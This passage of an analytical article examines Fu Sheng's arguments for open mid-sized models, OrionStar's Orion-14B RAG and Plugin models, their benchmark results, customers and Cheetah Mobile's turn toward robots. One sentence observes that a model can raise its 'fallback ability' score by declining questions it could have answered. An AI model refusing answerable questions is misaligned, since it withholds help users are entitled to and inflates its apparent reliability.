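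Idle hardware is a much smaller problem for a small model than for a large one, and here the figures support Fu's argument. Pan and colleagues estimate that Kimi-K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, needs $240,000 worth of chips, 120 times as much as Qwen3-30B. Kimi-K2 scores only slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with 82.4% to Qwen3-30B's 80.5%. A company that has already decided to keep its data on its own servers therefore has a good reason to start with a small model. It can also handle sensitive material on those servers and send the overflow to a hosted model, as Pan and colleagues suggest for mid-sized businesses.

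### The "stupid tax"

Fu's best-known remark on the subject came at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, where Fu called paying for a closed model a "stupid tax", Chinese slang for money that people lose by being gullible. According to TMTPost, Fu was referring to companies that spend millions a year on licences and API fees "only to have it as a showpiece that employees can't even use".

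Fu wanted open and closed models to develop together. "I am not entirely inclined towards the open-source camp," Fu said, adding that closed models might be slightly better because of the money and people behind them. The advantage of open models was that many researchers and small companies could use them and report what they found, which Fu compared to an army of ants.

The complaint about showpieces amounts to an argument for good applications. If employees can't use a model, free weights don't help them. Robin Li said much the same at the same conference, calling both open and closed models useless without applications (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). A failed project wastes less money if the company paid no licence fee. But an unused private server costs nearly as much as a busy one, while a hosted model that nobody uses costs almost nothing because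 API fees depend on use. Fu's example therefore counts against expensive licences and, to some extent, against private servers.

### The case for closed models

Li was the most prominent defender of closed models in China. In April 2024, he told Baidu staff that only closed models could earn enough to pay for the necessary computing power and talent, and that the best models in both China and the United States were closed (Liu, 2024, *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says*). He also rejected the comparison with open-source software such as Linux, arguing that programmers can read and improve Linux's code but not a list of parameters, and that Meta still did most of the work on its Llama models. In July, he added that open models were weaker than closed ones of the same size, so they had to be larger to catch up, which made them slower and more expensive to run.

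In Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024), Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of the security company 360, called it "nonsense" to claim that open models were inferior. Caixin also reports that Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province, considered closed models too expensive and risky, and found Alibaba's open Qwen-72B just as accurate. Xue Dong's team at East China University of Science and Technology built MindChat, a chatbot for psychological support, on open models after considering cost and data privacy. These examples support Fu's case for open weights and privacy more than his case for mid-sized models, since Qwen-72B has about five times as many parameters as Orion-14B.

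Open models can also run on shared cloud servers. Alibaba Cloud gives away the weights of its Qwen models and also sells access to Qwen and Llama on its own shared hardware. Li's point about idle chips is a good objection to private servers, but it doesn't apply to an open model in the cloud. All the participants also had something to sell. Baidu was charging for closed models, Alibaba wanted more cloud customers, and Fu was selling applications and private deployment.

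In February 2025, after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's open models, Baidu changed its position and announced that it would release its best model, ERNIE 4.5, as open source. Li said DeepSeek had taught the company that openness could greatly speed up adoption (Li, 2025, *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer*). This weakens Li's earlier claim that open models had no commercial advantage, though the economics of shared hardware remain the same.

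### Was scaling slowing down?

In July 2024 Fu told TMTPost that the scaling law had "somewhat slowed". This law is the finding that models improve predictably as developers add parameters, training data and computing power. Fu pointed to the delay of GPT-5 until 2025 and to shortages of electricity and data. He thought a slowdown suited Cheetah Mobile because it gave small open models and application developers an opportunity.

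GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025, but AI capabilities kept rising, as measured by the best score on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The index can't separate the effect of larger models from that of better training methods, so scaling itself may still have slowed, but the results matter more to a business choosing a model than how developers achieved them.

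Small models also improved, which matters more for Fu's case. Qwen3-30B scores 70.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 49.8% for the older Llama-3.3-70B, according to Pan and colleagues. Application developers got better small models without needing progress on the largest ones to stop. Fu had told investors in June 2024 that better models would make OrionStar's applications more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with his welcoming a slowdown a month later.

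In November 2024, Fu made a version of the argument that didn't depend on a slowdown. According to Sina Technology's *Cheetah mobile's Fu Sheng*, Fu said that existing models could already solve many problems even if they never improved, and that the best opportunities lay in high-quality data and in software frameworks for agents. Fu also predicted an explosion of AI applications in 2025. DataYuan says 2025 is widely regarded as the year agents took off, but Fu's January 2026 warnings about accuracy suggest that many of those products were not yet reliable enough for businesses.

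In the same January 2026 interview, Fu said that foundation models still had significant room to grow and that the United States was temporarily ahead of China. He argued that America's huge spending on data centres would make no commercial sense if models had stopped improving. This is weak evidence, because the spending shows only what investors expect. Still, Fu's position had clearly changed since July 2024, when he cited the computing power and electricity that scaling required as reasons to doubt it.

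However fast the largest models improve, a business still has to weigh a cheap open model against a stronger closed one. Suppose the open model completes 65% of a company's coding tasks at 10 cents each, and the closed model completes 85% at $1 each. On 100 tasks, the open model saves the company $90 but leaves it with 20 more failures. The company comes out ahead only if those failures cost less than $4.50 each to find and fix, which is four and a half minutes of work for a programmer paid $60 an hour.

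## What OrionStar built for businesses and how the release was received

Fu's case for mid-sized models relied heavily on the software around them. OrionStar offered businesses fine-tuned versions of Orion-14B and built applications on them, which could run entirely inside the customer's network. In sample conversations in OrionStar's README, the model introduces itself in Japanese and Korean as ChatMax, probably the name of the company's own assistant.

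### From a question to an answer

Suppose an employee asks, "Can I carry unused leave into next year, and how many days do I have left?" The answer to the first half is in the company's leave policy, and the answer to the second is in its personnel system. A system built on OrionStar's RAG and Plugin models would work roughly like this:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the company's documents into short passages and indexes them.
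2. When the question arrives, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning, such as the paragraph on carrying over leave.
3. Orion-14B-Chat-RAG receives the question and the passages, writes an answer and cites the passage it used. If none of the passages contains the answer, it should decline to answer.
4. Orion-14B-Chat-Plugin receives the question and a list of available tools, with the inputs each one needs. It picks the tool that looks up leave balances, notices that the employee number is missing and asks for it.
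5. The model writes the request, and ordinary software sends it to the personnel system. That software can first check whether the employee may see the record. The model then puts the result into a sentence.

The RAG model has a context length of 4,096 tokens, according to *orion-chat-rag*, a page in Xorbits' documentation for Xinference, a program for running models on one's own servers. The question, the passages and the answer must all fit within that limit. Eight 400-token passages leave about 900 tokens for everything else, which is enough for a question about employee leave but not for one that requires reading several long contracts.

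Running both models takes about 56 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, twice as much as running one. OrionStar did not release a compressed copy of either, but Xinference can compress the RAG model to 8 or 4 bits.

On its product page, *Born for Enterprise Applications*, OrionStar lists three fine-tuned versions that were not among the seven models it released. One turns ordinary text into structured data, for example by extracting the supplier, date and amount from an invoice. Another writes question-and-answer pairs covering a document's contents, and the third is for Japanese and Korean. Fu told investors that preparing answers for OrionStar's robots had previously taken a lot of manual work, but that the company could now simply give them documents.

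### OrionStar's tests of the RAG and Plugin models

OrionStar published test results for both models in the README but did not describe the tests in its technical report. The company gives only a short name for each measure. "Fallback ability" presumably means declining to answer when the documents don't contain the answer, and "AutoQA" probably means writing question-and-answer pairs.

| Measure | Orion-14B-Chat-RAG | GPT-4 | Qwen-72B-Chat (4-bit) | Qwen-14B-Chat |
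|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective answers, judged by keywords | 86 | 91 | 87 | 79 |
| Effective answers, judged by people | 87 | 94 | 89 | 77 |
| Quoting ability | 91 | 96 | 90 | 75 |
| Fallback ability | 97 | 95 | 32 | 47 |
| AutoQA | 73 | 75 | 67 | 68 |
| Data extraction | 71 | 86 | 76 | 72 |

Orion beat GPT-4 only on fallback ability, by two points. This ability matters to businesses because a made-up answer about leave or benefits can be worse than none. But a model can also score well on such a test by declining too often, and OrionStar does not report how often Orion declined questions it could have answered.

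OrionStar claimed at launch that Orion-14B could match a model with a hundred billion parameters, and the closest it came to testing this was a comparison with Qwen-72B. With a fifth of the parameters, Orion scored within two points of Qwen-72B on effective answers and quoting, and far higher on fallback ability. But OrionStar had fine-tuned Orion for this work, while Qwen-72B was a general chat model. A customer could fine-tune Qwen-72B in the same way, so the result is better evidence for fine-tuning than for small models. On data extraction, Orion scored slightly below even Qwen-14B.

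Some of the gaps may also reflect the instructions OrionStar used. Baichuan2-13B-Chat scored 85 for effective answers by keywords but 1 for quoting and 0 for fallback ability. The two low scores suggest that it did not answer in the format the testers expected, a format OrionStar's own model had probably learned in training.

On the product page, OrionStar describes the RAG version's results as "similar to trillion-parameter models". It probably had GPT-4 in mind, which many outsiders believe has more than a trillion parameters, though OpenAI has never published its size. OrionStar's own figures support the comparison for AutoQA and fallback ability but contradict it for data extraction, where GPT-4 leads by 15 points.

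The Plugin tests measured whether a model recognised what the user wanted when the request included all the necessary inputs, when an input was missing, and when no tool was needed:

| Situation | Orion-14B-Chat-Plugin | GPT-4 | Qwen-14B-Chat | Baichuan2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs given | 92.5% | 95% | 55% | 25% |
| An input missing | 60.32% | 52.38% | 0% | 0% |
| No tool needed | 90% | 70% | 50% | 0% |

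OrionStar does not give the number of questions, but it can be guessed from the percentages. The smallest test that can produce a score of 60.32% has 63 questions, with Orion answering 38 correctly and GPT-4 answering 33 (52.38%). The first row's scores fit a test of 40 questions, and the last row's fit a test of 10. If the tests were that small, GPT-4 led by one question in the first row, and Orion led by five in the second and two in the last, differences that chance could easily explain.

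Orion's lead over the two models of similar size is much clearer. Orion still failed about 40% of the time when an input was missing, as when the employee asking about leave forgets to give an employee number. A developer can avoid many of these failures by having ordinary software check for the number before sending the request. This is a good practical reason for the "application suite" Fu described to investors.

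### The customers named in June 2024

Fu described several projects on the June 2024 call, but the transcripts garble the customers' names. One project was a question-answering feature for the app of an institution called "Chengdu University" in Statementdog's transcript and "Kunlun University" in MarketBeat's. A machine-translated report by the online broker Futu (2024) lists a customer called "Chaos Academy". All three names probably refer to Hundun, a Chinese business school for entrepreneurs, whose name means "chaos".

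Fu spent more time on a service that helps residents apply for money from their housing fund. Employers and employees in China pay into these funds, and employees can withdraw or borrow the money for housing. Residents could use OrionStar's customer-service software through an app, a mini program in the messaging app WeChat, or one of the company's robots. The transcripts give the location as "Ucha" and "Yingshan", and Futu names "Ningxia Hope" as a customer, so the city was probably Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region. Ningxia Hope may have been a local contractor.

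Fu said this project took a long time, but that OrionStar set up a system for a second customer in only two or three weeks. That is encouraging for a company that wants to sell the same software repeatedly, though Fu did not say whether the second customer was another housing fund. Another fund would have similar rules and receive similar questions, whereas a retailer would need different documents and connections to different systems.

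Fu also said that OrionStar had reached about 97% accuracy in answering questions for a customer, and argued that a robot this accurate was as practical as a human guide. He did not explain how OrionStar measured accuracy or how hard the questions were. If the housing-fund service answered 1,000 questions a day at that rate, it would give about 30 wrong answers. That might be acceptable if the questions were about office hours, but not if they were about someone's eligibility for a loan.

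OrionStar hoped to turn such projects into standard products for customer service, business management and staff training. It did so at least for staff training. Its privacy policy of March 2025 covers 超级带教 (roughly "Super Mentor"), an app that uses OrionStar's language model to train companies' employees. OrionStar also says in the README that it has applied its skills in government, cloud services, international e-commerce and consumer goods. On the product page, it claims to have adapted its technology for more than a thousand enterprises, a figure that probably includes customers for its older speech and robot products.

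When an analyst asked about revenue and profit margins from private deployment, Fu said that OrionStar was still building up its first reference customers and was not paying much attention to margins. He preferred that OrionStar share revenue with partners. He gave no figures, so it is unclear whether these projects made money.

### What OrionStar's own model added

By June 2024, OrionStar was also fine-tuning "nearly all leading open-source foundation models" for its customers, in Fu's words. He said this took somewhat more than 100,000 examples and a lot of careful work. He admitted that no company in such a competitive market could easily claim an unbeatable technical advantage, and thought OrionStar's strength was its knowledge of what customers needed. If so, OrionStar could have built much the same business on Alibaba's Qwen models.

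However, Orion-14B was strong in Japanese and Korean for a model of its size, and Fu reported growing demand for OrionStar's delivery robots in Japan and South Korea. Before language models, most of the company's robots abroad spoke only English because adding another language took so much work.

Government approval may also have helped, because the exemption for internal use would not cover a housing-fund service open to the public. Futu reports that Orion-14B had completed both the filing for generative AI services and the algorithm filing for "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or altered content. If that is right, Fu and Cheetah Mobile's company history were each describing one of the two approvals.

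Fu said that training the model also taught OrionStar's engineers how to use language models in robots. The training cost relatively little. The 88 chips would have run for a combined total of about 140,000 to 173,000 hours. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental price that DeepSeek later assumed for the same type of chip, that comes to roughly $280,000 to $350,000, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Cheetah Mobile spent US$7.9 million on research and development in the first quarter of 2024. Orion-14B could therefore have been worth training for the experience and publicity, even if most customers ended up using other models.

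OrionStar later adopted a closed model, Google's Gemini, for some of its robots. Google Cloud's *OrionStar*, an undated customer story, describes how the company added Gemini to AgentOS, its operating system for robots. The story mentions Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it dates from 2025 or later. It reports an undefined "interaction accuracy" of 90%. It also describes a demonstration at an exhibition in Singapore, which OrionStar planned to extend to more countries. AgentOS can use several models, so Gemini did not necessarily replace Orion.

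OrionStar's use of Gemini doesn't contradict Fu's argument about data security, since visitors rarely ask a greeting robot anything confidential. It is harder to reconcile with his remark that closed models are a "stupid tax", because OrionStar was paying for one to handle multilingual conversation, supposedly one of its own model's strengths.

### Use by other developers

Developers could run Orion-14B with several popular programs soon after its release. OrionStar's README gives instructions for vLLM, which serves a model to many users at once, and llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers. OrionStar also offers the chat model in llama.cpp's file format, and the Hugging Face page *Orion 14B Base GGUF* offers the base model in the same format. NVIDIA's *Orion*, a page in the documentation for its NeMo AutoModel software, lists the base and chat models as ready for fine-tuning. NVIDIA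 describes Orion as a bilingual Chinese and English model and doesn't mention the Japanese and Korean that OrionStar promoted.

This support made Orion-14B easier to adopt, but it is weak evidence that many people used the model. Such programs support many models, including obscure ones, and adding one that resembles LLaMA takes little work.

Orion's design is close to LLaMA's but not identical, so it needs its own code. OrionStarAI's *Orion-14B-Chat* tells users of the Transformers library to turn on "trust_remote_code", a setting that lets Python code downloaded with the model run on their machine. A company that chose private deployment for security would need to read that code first.

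The clearest example of another company building on Orion is Llamion ("Llamafied Orion"), which the South Korean company VAIV made by converting Orion into the standard LLaMA format. Software written for LLaMA can then run Llamion without special code. According to the model page, vaiv's *GeM2-Llamion-14B-Base*, the developers used parameter mapping to move Orion's weights into the corresponding parts of a LLaMA model. Because the two designs don't match exactly, they also used "offline knowledge transfer", which presumably means training the new model to reproduce the original's behaviour from saved outputs.

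VAIV released Llamion as the second generation of its own GeM models and said it had developed the series for its main business needs. VAIV could choose from many open-weight models, so its decision to put this much work into Orion is better evidence of the model's value than a place on a list of supported models. Orion's strong Korean scores probably influenced the choice. Because OrionStar had released the weights, VAIV could also change the model's architecture without OrionStar's help.

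### Revenue and the move to robots

Cheetah Mobile (2024) reported that its "AI and others" category brought in RMB81.3 million in the first quarter of 2024, or 42.7% of the company's revenue. That was 62.1% more than the RMB50.1 million from a year earlier, when the company had not yet included OrionStar in its accounts. Cheetah Mobile attributed most of the increase of about RMB31 million to deliveries of service robots after it took control of OrionStar. Language-model projects for businesses probably accounted for only a small part of the category.

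The company's operating loss, excluding share-based pay and the amortisation of assets from acquisitions, grew from RMB41.5 million to RMB66.4 million over the same period. MarketBeat's transcript mistakenly gives the loss in dollars, which makes it look about seven times as large. Thomas Ren, the chief financial officer, told investors that the increase came mainly from investment in language models. In the written results, the company attributed it to staff and hardware costs from the OrionStar acquisition. The two explanations overlap because OrionStar's staff included the people who developed the models, but robot hardware has little to do with Orion-14B.

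Fu expected the share of revenue from "AI and others" to reach about 50% by the end of 2024. In September, Cheetah Mobile (2024) reported that the share had fallen to 39.3% in the second quarter, when the adjusted operating loss was RMB62.5 million. The decline took the share further from Fu's forecast, but one quarter is too short to prove the forecast wrong.

OrionStar's plans for its next language model also became more modest. At the launch in January, OrionStar said it was developing a mixture-of-experts model to rival trillion-parameter models "in all aspects". In June, Fu said the model was still in training and would not have many more parameters than Orion-14B. A server has to store all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, including the inactive ones, so a much larger model would not have fit Fu's plan to use a single high-end server.

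Fu added that OrionStar would direct more of its own training towards robots, including robotic arms. The company had always expected its language-model and robot businesses to support each other, and some customers were buying language-model applications and robots together. Fu described the long-term business as selling robots with additional services. In July 2025, Cheetah Mobile acquired UFACTORY, a maker of lightweight robotic arms.

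By late 2026, the company was reporting its results in different categories. Cheetah Mobile (2026) gives these figures for the third quarter:

| Segment | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Adjusted operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Services | RMB114.7 million | −19.5% | RMB14.8 million profit |
| Global Enterprise Services | RMB64.1 million | −37.8% | RMB1.9 million profit |
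| Robotics and others | RMB62.2 million | +48.3% | RMB23.9 million loss |

"Robotics and others" brought in less than "AI and others" had in early 2024, but this doesn't show that OrionStar's business shrank, because the two categories cover different activities and enterprise services now have their own segment. Robot revenue was growing quickly, partly thanks to UFACTORY, and the segment's loss had fallen by almost half in a year. Cheetah Mobile's operations as a whole still lost money that quarter, but the company made a net profit of RMB63.4 million, mainly because it sold a stake in a company with gaming-related businesses.

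Cheetah Mobile does not report separate revenue for enterprise language models. In June 2024, Futu quoted Fu as calling private language-model applications the key to rebuilding the company's growth. In his comments on the 2026 results, Fu discussed robots and did not mention private language models.
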